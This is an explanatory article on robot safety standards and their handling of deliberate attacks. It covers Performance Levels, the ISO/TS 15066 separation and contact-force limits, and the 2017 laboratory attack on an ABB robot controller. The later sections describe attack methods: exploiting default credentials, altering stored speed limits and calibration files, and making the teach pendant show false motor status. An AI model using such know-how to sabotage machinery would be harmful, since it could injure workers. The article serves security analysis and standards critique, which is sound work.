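# Collaborative robot safety standards and the problem of malicious control

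## How an industrial robot is judged safe

An industrial robot is a programmable arm with motorized joints that welds, lifts, packs or assembles things in a factory. For decades these arms worked behind fences, and people stayed out while they moved. Since the late 2000s manufacturers have also sold lighter arms, commonly called cobots, for tasks in which a person and the moving robot share the same space. Such tasks are now called collaborative applications. Any of these arms can injure someone, so before one is put into use, somebody has to show that it is safe enough, and international standards set out how to do that.

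Those standards grew out of experience with accidents caused by worn parts, software faults, and tired or hurried people. Factories have since connected their robots to networks, which exposes the robots to adversaries, meaning people or programs that try to make a robot do what its operator does not want. How much assurance a safety certificate gives against an adversary depends on how engineers decide that a robot is safe.

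### The family of standards

Most of the rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards institutes, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical matters. Their machine standards have three tiers. Type-A standards cover basic concepts that apply to all machines, type-B standards address one aspect of safety across many machines, and type-C standards give detailed requirements for one kind of machine. Where a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence.

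ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), better known as ISO 12100, is the top-level standard and sets out how to assess and reduce risk. (ISO uses the same main title for many standards, so engineers go by the numbers.) Two type-B standards for control systems sit below it, ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), and IEC 62061. They overlap a good deal, but IEC 62061 grew out of electrical and electronic controls, while ISO 13849-1 also covers hydraulic and pneumatic ones. ISO and the IEC tried for some years to merge the two standards and gave up in October 2015 (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, *Functional safety of machine controls*, 2019). In a survey the two bodies ran during that attempt, 90% of 715 respondents used ISO 13849-1.

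Robots have their own type-C standard, ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a working application. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the third edition of Part 1, replaced the 2011 edition. The 2025 revision incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066:2016, a separate document on contact forces and separation distances, and added cybersecurity requirements, which the 2011 edition did not have.

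### Assessing the risk

Suppose a cobot will hand parts to a worker at a bench. Under ISO 12100, the designer first determines the machine's limits: what it is for, how people might misuse it, how much room it needs, and how long it will serve. The designer then lists the hazards, which are potential sources of harm. For example, the gripper might trap a finger against the bench, or the part might have a sharp edge. For each hazard, the designer estimates the risk, which combines the severity and probability of harm, and decides whether it needs reducing. The designer must assume that an unprotected hazard will eventually hurt somebody.

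The designer should first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add safeguards if the hazard remains, and only then use warnings and instructions. The assessment starts again after each change.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions of ISO 10218 chapter by chapter and finds that the new edition relies more on the ISO 12100 risk assessment procedure. The 2011 edition of Part 1 had its own list of six matters for the robot's risk assessment. The corresponding chapter of the 2025 edition has a single requirement, to carry out the assessment according to ISO 12100:2010. The robot maker's basic assessment therefore omits anything that ISO 12100 omits, unless another clause requires it.

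Some remedies, such as rounding a sharp edge, need no electronics. Others depend on the control system working correctly, for example by stopping the arm in time, and this part of safety is called functional safety. A safety function is one protective action of the control system, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop. Its safety parameters are the stored settings that it enforces (the maximum speed, the maximum force, and the space the arm may enter).

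Hauke and colleagues describe the decision tree that ISO 13849-1 uses to determine how dependable a safety function must be. Its three branchings cover whether the injury would heal or be permanent or fatal, whether the person is often in the danger zone (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether the person could still get out of the way. The answers lead to one of five Performance Levels (PL), from a, the least demanding, to e. A permanent injury, frequent presence and a fair chance of avoiding the arm lead to PL d.

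ISO 10218-1, the type-C standard for robots, settles much of this in advance. Its 2011 edition set PL d as the general requirement for all robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition keeps PL d for most arms but allows PL b for a new Class I, whose moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm per second.

### What Performance Level d promises

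Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anybody, but it causes an injury only if someone is in the way at the time. IEC 62061 uses another scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), and Hauke and colleagues place both scales on the same axis. The table combines their comparison with the PL ranges that Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* reproduces from the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1. The last column converts the worst rate in each range into years of continuous running.

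| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Average time to a dangerous failure, at the worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | about 1 year |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 11 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 1 | about 38 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 2 | about 114 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 | about 1,140 years |

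The 114-year figure for PL d is a million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. It is an average, so an individual machine may fail sooner. Calculations of this kind usually assume a service life of twenty years. At the worst rate PL d allows, a safety function running continuously for that long has about a 16% chance of failing dangerously. Together, 10,000 such robots would average about 88 dangerous failures a year. Most factories do not run every robot around the clock, so the true count would be lower.

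Engineers reach a given performance level by using reliable components, self-tests that detect faults, and duplicate channels, so that if one channel fails, the other still stops the arm. Besides limiting the failure rate, ISO 13849-1 has rules for developing the software and for avoiding design mistakes, which failure rates don't capture well.

### Manufacturer, integrator and user

ISO treats an industrial robot as partly completed machinery because the arm alone has no gripper, no task and nobody working beside it. The manufacturer is responsible for the arm and its built-in safety functions. The integrator, the company that builds the arm into a working application, is responsible for the safety of the whole application, including the tool, workpiece, layout, sensors and limits. The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because, in ISO's view, only an application can be shown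 to be collaborative, since an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a knife.

In the 2025 vocabulary, the user is the organisation responsible for running the robot, usually the employer, while the operator is the person who works with it. American guidance divides the work similarly. According to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a law firm's summary of advice from the US workplace safety agency, the manufacturer is responsible for inherently safe design, the integrator for protective controls and guarding, and the employer for training.

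Responsibility for security is harder to divide than responsibility for safety. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-4, 2018) gives machine makers guidance on cyber attacks that could affect safety. According to the report, the manufacturer mostly completes safety measures before the machine first goes into use, while several parties have to maintain security measures for as long as the machine exists. The manufacturer and integrator should provide the means to update software and control access. The user alone is responsible for keeping the protection current, closing unused connections and managing passwords. The report adds that no party can pass its responsibility to another and that none has all the information it needs. This is realistic, but each of the three could easily assume that another has dealt with the problem.

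### Foreseeable misuse and sabotage

The limits of the machine include what ISO 12100 calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a worker might reach in to free a jammed part without stopping the arm. Such misuse can be deliberate, as when people tape over sensors that slow them down. ISO 13849-1:2023 has a clause on reducing the motivation to defeat safety functions.

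ISO/TR 22100-4 classifies attacks through a computer system as intentional abuse and criminal acts, not reasonably foreseeable misuse, which puts them outside the scope of ISO 12100 and of the safety law behind it. The designer should foresee a technician entering a dangerously high speed limit by mistake, but the risk assessment need not cover an intruder entering the same value on purpose. This is a little odd, since the arm would hit the worker just as hard in both cases.

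The reasoning is legal. ISO's example is the European Machinery Directive of 2006, which ties the manufacturer's duties to the intended purpose and to what the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The argument does not depend on attacks being rare or surprising. The same technical report describes them as a growing threat, gives the example of an attacker raising speeds or forces to dangerous levels, and advises manufacturers to take attacks into account. But this advice is only guidance, and a manufacturer can comply fully with ISO 12100:2010 without following it.

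ISO is revising ISO 12100. A draft from December 2024 keeps illegal misuse outside the risk assessment but adds that "cybersecurity attacks with potential impacts to safety should be considered". In standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. That draft and its successor, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), also contain a new subclause on cybersecurity and protection against corruption. Publication is due in April 2027, so the 2010 edition still applies.

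### Random failure and deliberate attack

A failure rate of less than once in a million hours for a safety function does not cover failures from every cause, because of how engineers calculate it. The models in ISO's draft technical report 13849-3, for instance, assume that each component fails at a constant rate. The calculation also relies on separate components failing mostly independently of one another. These are decent approximations for worn relays and broken wires. If two robots each have the worst failure rate allowed for PL d, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in a trillion.

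A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an adversary do something the designer meant to prevent. A software vulnerability is present in every robot that runs the same version, so an adversary only has to find it once. The number of compromised robots might stay at zero for ten years and then reach several thousand in an afternoon, which a constant hourly rate cannot describe.

Safety engineers already know about faults that can affect every channel of a duplicated system at once. A power surge can knock out both channels, and designers must take measures against such common cause failures. A programming mistake is also present in every copy. Under a note in ISO 12100:2010, the standard's concept of failure does not apply to items consisting only of software. A vulnerability is similar to a programming mistake, and careful development reduces both, but they are triggered differently. An ordinary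 bug surfaces when an unusual combination of speed, load and timing comes up in normal work, and tests that imitate normal work have a chance of finding it first. An adversary looks for such a combination, produces it and chooses when. Duplicate channels don't help much either, because two processors that have received the same altered speed limit will produce matching results.

ISO/TR 22100-4 rates attacks in words, not numbers. It gives the safety relevance of an attempt to create a hazard for people as "unlikely but possible", and of a terrorist act as "likely". Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) are more hopeful about quantifying attacks. In *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, they propose game theory, which models attacker and defender as players who each choose among moves according to what they stand to gain. Such a model can help a company decide where to spend its security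 budget. But its output depends on who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, and it changes when either side learns something new, so adding it to a failure rate for relays would make little sense.

Security specialists mostly record individual flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability, and a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. A flaw that scores 9 would be serious if exploited, but the score does not measure how likely that is. Zhu and colleagues favour an extension made for robots, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System.

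### Checksums and signatures

The same difference appears in how a controller protects its safety parameters. A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer piece of data. If the data change, the checksum almost always changes too, so comparing the new checksum with the old one reveals the change. Hartmann and colleagues list checksums among the verification mechanisms that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 specifies for setting safety parameters by software.

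A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so if a fault scrambles the stored settings at random, the chance that they still match the old checksum is about one in 4.3 billion. That is good enough for almost any purpose. But the rule for calculating a checksum is usually not secret, so a person who can change both the speed limit and the stored checksum can make them match, and the comparison will not detect the change. A 64-bit checksum would not make this any harder, although it would make accidental matches far rarer.

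Cryptographic signatures let a controller detect altered data. The signer calculates the signature with a secret key, and the controller checks it with a matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. Someone who alters the data without the secret key has no practical way to produce a valid signature. The protection depends on the key staying secret and on the controller rejecting data that fail the check.

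This is fairly simple for the maker's own software, since only the maker needs to sign it. Speed and force limits are harder, because someone at the plant must be able to change them when the task changes. That requires authentication, which means verifying the identity of a user, program or device before granting access.

Zhu and colleagues describe a case of ineffective authentication in the MiR-100, a wheeled robot that carries goods around factories and uses laser scanners to stop before it hits anything. Nobody had changed the safety controller's factory default password during integration, and researchers could reach the controller over the robot's wireless network and alter its program. The robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The researchers could also disable the emergency stop. No component had failed, so a calculation of dangerous failures per hour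 would have given the same result before and after the change. The manufacturer acknowledged the vulnerability and has since fixed it.

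## ISO/TS 15066 and the limits on human contact

Part 2 of ISO 10218:2011 allowed people to work beside a moving robot and listed four ways of protecting them, but it gave no details on how to apply these methods. For example, it did not specify how hard a robot arm could acceptably bump into a worker. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, added formulas and a table of limits for the human body. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes for subjects that are still developing, and it supplements the 2011 standard without replacing any part of it. Integrators used the two together for about nine years.

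### The four kinds of collaborative operation

ISO/TS 15066 keeps the four methods of the 2011 standard and lets integrators combine them. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes each one. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still with its power on while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, the arm moves only when the operator leads it. Speed and separation monitoring adjusts the robot's speed according to its distance from the person, and power and force limiting keeps any contact below set limits.

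Only power and force limiting allows the robot to run into a person during its programmed movement. But all four methods depend on a controller that measures something and reacts in time. The specification's introduction states that "the integrity of the safety-related control system is of major importance".

### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring has to stop the robot before an approaching person can reach it. The specification therefore defines a protective separation distance, Sp, which is the shortest distance allowed between the person and any dangerous moving part:

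Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person can move before the robot has come to rest.
- Sr is how far the robot travels while its control system is still reacting.
- Ss is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

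The integrator can calculate one fixed distance from worst-case values or have the system recalculate it continuously from current speeds. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds. The person can walk 0.8 m in that half second. The robot covers 0.1 m while reacting and 0.2 m while braking. If the last three terms add another 0.2 m, the separation distance is 1.3 m, and most of that is the person's walking. At 2 m/s with the same brakes, the robot needs 0.8 seconds to brake, and the distance grows to about 2.6 m. A sensor field laid out for the slower speed would then trigger the stop much too late.

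*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains, citing ISO 13849-1, that the reaction times in the formula must be worst-case values that allow for hardware faults. These values cover a slow processor or a failing sensor, but not a robot that someone has set to run faster than the integrator assumed.

Large distances also waste time, because the robot slows down whenever anything comes near. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, point out that most systems cannot distinguish a worker from a driverless cart and slow down for both. They propose thermal cameras to recognise people, so the robot can keep a shorter distance from carts. That would save time, but the worker's safety would then also depend on the recognition software.

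### Limits based on pain

Power and force limiting allows contact between robot and person, so it needs a numerical limit on that contact. The specification distinguishes two kinds. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp part of the body against something else, such as a hand between the gripper and the bench. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, as when the robot's arm bumps the shoulder of someone who can step back.

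The limits began with IFA, the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety. According to its page *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, IFA first drew up requirements for workplaces with collaborative robots as a recommendation, and ISO/TS 15066 later standardised them. The pain data came from the University of Mainz, where researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and measured the pressure at which each person began to feel pain, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

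The limits are therefore set at the onset of pain rather than injury, partly because most injury data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which tell us little about bruises in living people. Pain generally begins before injury does, so Zanella and colleagues consider pain a cautious substitute.

The Mainz measurements used slow, sustained pressure. For transient contacts, which last less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the quasi-static values, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The specification also sets separate limits for force and pressure. A rounded elbow joint and the corner of a metal part may push with the same force, but the corner concentrates it on a much smaller area and can exceed the pressure limit while the force is still within its own limit.

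### From force to speed

A robot cannot measure the force of a collision before it happens, so the integrator needs a speed limit that will keep the force low enough. The specification derives this limit from a simple model of two masses and a spring. One mass represents the robot, the other represents the struck part of the body, and the spring represents the soft tissue between them.

When they collide, the spring compresses, slowing the robot and pushing the body part away. The spring is at its shortest when both masses are moving at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. Zanella and colleagues show that the spring has then absorbed energy equal to ½μv². Here v is the robot's speed relative to the person before contact, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the robot's effective mass mR with the body part's effective mass mH:

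μ = (mR × mH) / (mR + mH)

A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(μ × k)

The permitted speed is the force limit divided by √(μ × k). The specification's rule of thumb for the robot's effective mass is half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole payload. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load would count as 15 kg.

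Suppose that robot, with its effective mass of 15 kg, could strike a worker in the chest. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a transient force limit of 280 N. The reduced mass is 15 × 40 / 55, or about 10.9 kg, so the permitted speed is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s. At that speed, the impact would compress the chest by about 11 mm.

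The table repeats this calculation for other parts of the body. It uses the specification's quasi-static limits, stiffnesses and masses, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones.

| Body region | Quasi-static limit | Transient limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Permitted speed for a 15 kg robot |
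|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.20 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s |

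The specification allows a high speed for contact with the hands because they are light and the robot pushes them aside. For the lower leg, it uses the weight of the whole body because a standing person cannot easily pull the leg away. If the robot could hit more than one of these regions, the lowest of their speed limits applies.

The formula assumes that the body part can recoil. If the worker's chest is against a wall, it cannot, and Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body's mass as infinite. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N, the permitted speed then drops to about 0.23 m/s.

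### Criticism of the limits

ISO wrote that it expected the force values to change in later editions. Published criticism concerns the values, the definitions and the collision model. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently. In one place it distinguishes them only by whether the person can recoil, and in another it also considers how long the contact lasts. Many cobots back away as soon as they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand against a table for only a fraction of a second. Integrators can reasonably classify that contact either way, because the hand is clamped but only briefly.

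The choice greatly changes the permitted speed. For one commercial arm, the Universal Robots UR10e, the limit against a hand was 1.25 m/s on one reading and 0.28 m/s on another. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial robots in clamped collisions. They did not try the higher speeds against the hand because they expected forces above the 500 N their instrument could take. Even at the lower speed, where the model predicted 280 N, a Techman arm reached 427 N at one position. For the back, the model mostly overestimated the force. In one test it predicted 420 N, but a Franka Emika arm produced 191 N.

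These results show that an integrator can follow a plausible reading of the specification and still exceed its limits. The collisions were clamped, so the results do not show that the formula fails when a person is free to recoil. Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring the forces in such cases, which they estimate takes more than five hours for three contact points and two body regions. The integrator would have to repeat the measurements whenever the installation changes.

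Others find the resulting speeds too low. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit "severely conservative", partly because the rule for the robot's effective mass usually overestimates it. Zanella and colleagues agree that the rule is often too cautious. But an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of impact, and in some postures the rule underestimates it, which makes the calculated speed too high.

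### The stored limit

However good the calculation is, someone still has to enter the resulting limit in the robot's safety settings. A Performance Level measures how reliably the safety function enforces that limit, not whether the limit is correct.

In the chest example, the correct setting is 0.54 m/s. If someone changes it to 1.08 m/s, the safety function will enforce the new value just as reliably. Force is proportional to speed in this model, so the peak force on the chest doubles to 560 N, twice the force limit. The protection therefore depends on the stored limit being correct, and researchers have since altered such limits on real arms.

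ISO/TS 15066 also made the stored limits more important by allowing them to replace a robot's traditional enabling device, a switch that the operator must hold while working close to the arm, for instance to program it. Manufacturers can leave this switch out if the robot's design or its safety limits give equivalent protection. Limits that replace the switch must always be active and must be low enough for programming and maintenance as well as normal work. This is sensible for a light, slow arm, but protection then depends on a setting in the controller instead of a switch in the operator's hand.

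Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose control software that makes the arm respond to a collision as if it were lighter, so that the same force limit permits a higher speed. The arm's effective mass would then depend on software too.

### What the texts required against unauthorised change

The clause on protective measures in ISO/TS 15066 requires that people be able to view and document the active safety settings together with a unique identifier, such as a checksum, so that they can easily spot a change. It also requires the settings to be protected against "unauthorized and unintentional changes by password protection or similar security measures".

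Read generously, the second requirement covers an intruder on the network as well as a curious colleague, since neither is authorised. But the clause has no equivalent of a Performance Level for judging whether the password protection is good enough. It sets no minimum password strength and does not prohibit keeping the factory default, as happened with the MiR-100.

The identifier has a similar weakness, because it helps only if someone compares it with the documented one. The clause does not require the robot to stay still when the two differ. Elsewhere, the specification requires a protective stop after any detected failure in the safety-related parts of the control system, but a controller that correctly enforces the wrong limit has not failed in this sense.

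The specification also calls for designers to consider who has access to the robot, restrict access to authorised operators, and allow for "error or misuse (intentional or unintentional) by operator". The intentional misuse it covers is by the operator, who works at the machine and is also the person most likely to get hurt.

Work on hazard analysis often makes the same assumption. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, built a simulated worker that learns to provoke dangerous collisions, for example by reaching around a barrier. They tested it ten times in each of six simulated workplaces, all with a deliberate safety flaw. It missed the flaw in one of the 60 runs, compared with seven for a worker that acted at random. This is a useful way to find a badly placed sensor, but the simulated worker can only walk, bend and reach,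 and the robot's controller keeps following its original settings.

Neither ISO/TS 15066 nor the 2011 standard required anyone to assess whether an attacker could reach the controller through a network. The specification came closest to addressing attackers with its password requirement.

### Why security was left to others

This omission is defensible for a robot with no connection to the office network or the internet. Anyone who wants to change its speed limit has to walk up to it, and a password and a locked door will stop most such people. Hartmann and colleagues say the main change was connecting robots to company networks and the internet, which lets someone outside the factory reprogram a robot or switch off its safety functions.

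Security also had its own standards. Gleirscher and colleagues list IEC 62443 for industrial control systems, ISO 27001 for how an organisation manages security, and ISO 15408 for product security requirements. The two fields calculate risk differently. Safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a hazard by its severity, while security specialists also consider who has access and how an attack would affect confidentiality or the business. A committee that knows about pain thresholds and braking distances is probably not the right one to write rules about encryption.

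ISO/TS 15066 did not refer readers to the security standards. It listed six documents as indispensable for its application, covering robots, risk assessment, emergency stops, the placement of safeguards and electrical equipment, but none on security. Gleirscher and colleagues describe safety and security standards as "largely isolated with very little alignment". They cite one attempt to connect them, the technical report IEC TR 63069, which advises engineers to establish a secure perimeter first and then carry out the safety analysis inside it. ISO/TS 15066 in effect relied on such a perimeter but made no one responsible for building it.

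The isolation argument also weakened over time. ISO published guidance in 2018 on cyber attacks that could affect machine safety, but when it reviewed ISO/TS 15066 in 2022, it confirmed the specification without issuing a new edition.

### The move into ISO 10218-2:2025

Hartmann and colleagues traced where each part of the specification went when ISO moved most of it into ISO 10218-2:2025. The separation formulas are in a binding annex, and the limits for the 29 body regions are in an informative annex that the main text refers to. The new edition requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, and to specifically assess the risk of contact with the face or head. According to Zanella and colleagues, the contact limits did not change, so the 15 kg robot in the example may still approach a worker's chest at 0.54 m/s.

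## The laboratory attack on an ABB robot arm, 2017

Researchers from Politecnico di Milano, a technical university, and the security company Trend Micro took over a factory robot through its computers when ISO 10218:2011 and ISO/TS 15066 were the current robot safety documents. They presented the results in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference. They knew of earlier work on drones and remotely operated surgical robots, but of no systematic analysis of industrial robot controllers. *Rogue Robots* (Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, 2017), a companion report for a wider audience, describes the same experiment and adds a count of industrial routers exposed on the internet.

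### The robot and its controller

The arm was an ABB IRB 140, which has six joints and can carry 6 kg. It is a conventional industrial robot, not a cobot, and has to work inside a cage. With the controller, cage, cabling and installation, the set-up cost about $75,000.

The controller contains several computers. The main computer runs the task program, plans the arm's path and communicates with the factory network. An axis computer drives the motors and reads the positions of the joints. The operator uses a teach pendant, which looks like a heavy tablet with a joystick, to program the robot and move it manually.

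A separate safety board, built mostly from relays and simple circuits, blocks the robot when a dangerous condition occurs. Users cannot program this board, and the pendant's emergency stop and enabling switch have their own wiring to it. The pendant's display, however, runs software that it downloads from the main computer.

Quarta and colleagues found that anyone who could reach the main computer over the network could take complete control of it without a valid password. The causes were fairly ordinary. Some login details were the same on every controller and the owner could not change them, the software mishandled some incoming data, and the controller did not check that new software came from ABB. The computers inside the controller also trusted one another, so an attacker who controlled the main computer could also control the pendant. The researchers learned most of what they needed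 from freely available documentation.

The controller encrypted some files that held safety-critical settings, but the researchers could work out the keys from the controller's software. Like a checksum, the encryption therefore offered little protection against deliberate changes. Passwords had similarly weak protection. ABB told the researchers that this was by design, because the login system was meant more for safety than for security, giving users different roles and keeping them from making mistakes. That is a sensible way to stop a technician from changing the wrong setting, but it would not delay an intruder for long.

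### Five kinds of attack

Quarta and colleagues set three requirements for a robot. It should sense and move accurately, its controller should not let bad control logic damage the machine, and it should keep people safe, which includes giving operators correct information and letting them stop the arm. They then described five kinds of attack that would violate at least one of these requirements, but carried out only some of the attacks on the equipment.

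| What the attacker changes | Possible effect | Evidence in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Control settings | The arm moves inaccurately or unexpectedly | The researchers shifted the arm's path by almost 2 mm |
| Calibration | The arm moves erratically and may damage itself | The researchers altered the files but did not start the arm |
| Task program | The robot makes defective products | Argument only, although the researchers could load their own code |
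| Displayed state | The operator wrongly believes that the motors are off | The researchers made the real pendant show this |
| Actual state | The robot leaves manual mode without the operator noticing | Argument from the software of another ABB robot |

The control settings determine how strongly the controller corrects a joint that is out of position. The researchers halved the strength of one such correction and had the arm follow a straight line. Its path differed from the normal one by less than 2 mm, and according to Maggi and colleagues, an operator standing beside the robot would not have noticed. An error of that size does not endanger anyone near the arm, but it could ruin a machined part or weaken a weld in a car body, endangering whoever later drives the car.

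Speed limits for manual mode and the characteristics of the brakes belong to the same group of settings. Quarta and colleagues argued that an attacker might get around safety measures by changing them, but reported no test of this on the ABB arm. (Other researchers did override safety parameters remotely, on a Universal Robots cobot.)

The calibration attack would have been more violent. It was meant to force the joints past their physical limits so that the robot collapsed on itself. The researchers altered the calibration files on the controller but did not start the robot. Instead, they showed the files to the technician who normally operated it, who confirmed that the effect would be destructive. They also read the code that supervises speed and position, and found that someone who controlled the main computer could easily bypass its checks. Stopping there was reasonable given the price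 of the arm, but only a test could have shown whether something else in the controller would have halted the arm first.

The team changed the pendant's software so that it displayed manual mode with the motors off when the robot was actually in automatic mode with the motors on. An attacker could then have started a program while the operator thought it was safe to approach.

The operator selects the IRB 140's actual mode with a physical key on the controller, but on ABB's YuMi, a cobot that works beside people without a cage, the operator does it in software on the pendant. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but they studied its pendant software and found evidence that an attacker could switch modes without the operator's involvement.

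*Rogue Robots* states in its conclusion that all five kinds of attack were demonstrated in the laboratory, but the experiments described in the two publications do not fully support this. Both publications describe the same three attempts. Two visibly affected the equipment, and the third ended before the arm moved.

### ABB's response

The false display looks like the most dangerous of these results, but ABB disputed the danger. In a reply that Maggi and colleagues added to their report on 18 May 2017, the company said the display is for information only and is not part of the safety system. Anyone who enters the guarded area in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the pendant shows. ABB added that the safety functions followed ISO 10218-1:2011 and achieved PL d with a category 3 design, in which a single fault does not disable the protection.

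With a caged arm, the certified safety functions would have protected people from this attack, although their designers had only accidents in mind. The stop depends on the guarding around the cell and the safety board, and the researchers did not report defeating either. One of them, Pogliani, agreed in *Breaking… the laws of robotics* that the safeguards required by the standards keep the operator safe even when the display shows false information.

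But ABB's answer relies on the fence, and a collaborative application may not have one. On a robot whose mode switch is also software, such as the YuMi, an attacker who controls the pendant can do much more.

Maggi and colleagues replied that, according to their survey of robot users, some installations do not follow the standards. That is probably true, but the published answers are weak evidence for it, because none of the questions was about compliance. The closest result is that 11 of 18 respondents had customised their safety measures, but the researchers' examples of customisation include sensors that track people, which could well make a workplace safer.

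ABB confirmed all of the flaws, patched or mitigated them, and published an advisory before the paper appeared so that customers had time to update. A few were difficult to remove completely because the controller relied on them when starting up. The manufacturer of the router ABB used for remote maintenance also fixed a flaw the team had found.

Factories still had to install the updates. Quarta and colleagues pointed out that customers put off updating because it can interrupt production or introduce new faults, and that robots stay in service for a very long time. As a result, some flaws remain in working robots long after they become public.

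### How many robots an attacker could reach

The attack required a network connection to the controller. To find out how common such access was, the researchers spent about two weeks searching public services that catalogue internet-connected devices. They found 28 entries for robots: nine each for FANUC and Yaskawa, five for ABB, four for Kawasaki and one for Mitsubishi.

For ethical reasons, Quarta and colleagues did not connect to any of the devices, so 28 is a count of search entries, not confirmed machines. They list five ABB entries but mention only three distinct ABB controllers, one of which had its login system switched off. The search must also have missed some robots, because it covered only the largest manufacturers and one type of network service. Even so, 28 is tiny compared with the 1.3 million industrial robots that the industry's federation expected to be in use by 2018.

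Industrial routers were far easier to find. These devices connect factory machines to the internet or a mobile network, often so that the manufacturer can maintain the machines remotely. In late March 2017, Maggi and colleagues counted 83,673 exposed routers from twelve brands, about 5,000 of which required no authentication. Sierra Wireless accounted for 60% of the total. Such a router may serve a robot, a pump or something else, so the count does not measure how many robots an attacker could have reached. Pogliani wrote that robots are usually not exposed on the internet, and named physical access and infected computers as other ways to reach them.

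For their survey, the researchers contacted 50 experts and received 20 answers, more than half from academics. Five of 18 respondents said their robot controllers were accessible from the internet, and five of 18 enforced no access control on the robot. Only two of 17 had ever had the robots' network audited. Eight of 17 considered a cyber attack on robots realistic. Quarta and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistically significant results. The high share of academics also makes the survey a poor guide to ordinary factories.

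The researchers were less consistent about how hard such an attack would be. In conference slides, Quarta, Maggi and Pogliani called the barrier to entry "quite high, budget-wise". But the paper notes that second-hand ABB arms with the same type of controller sold for about $25,000 to $35,500, and that a free simulator shared most of its code with the real controller. Those prices would put off a hobbyist, but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

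### Why the standards did not cover attackers

Quarta and colleagues also examined the safety standards of the time, including both parts of ISO 10218:2011. They found detailed requirements for stopping functions, pendant controls and speed, and a few clauses with "mild security implications", but nothing that explicitly included an adversary in the risk assessment. This is a fair reading of the 2011 edition but not of the 2025 one.

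In *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* (2019), Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues traced this gap to the standards' focus on faults and unintentional mistakes. The standards restricted changes to safety-related software but lacked a systematic approach to security.

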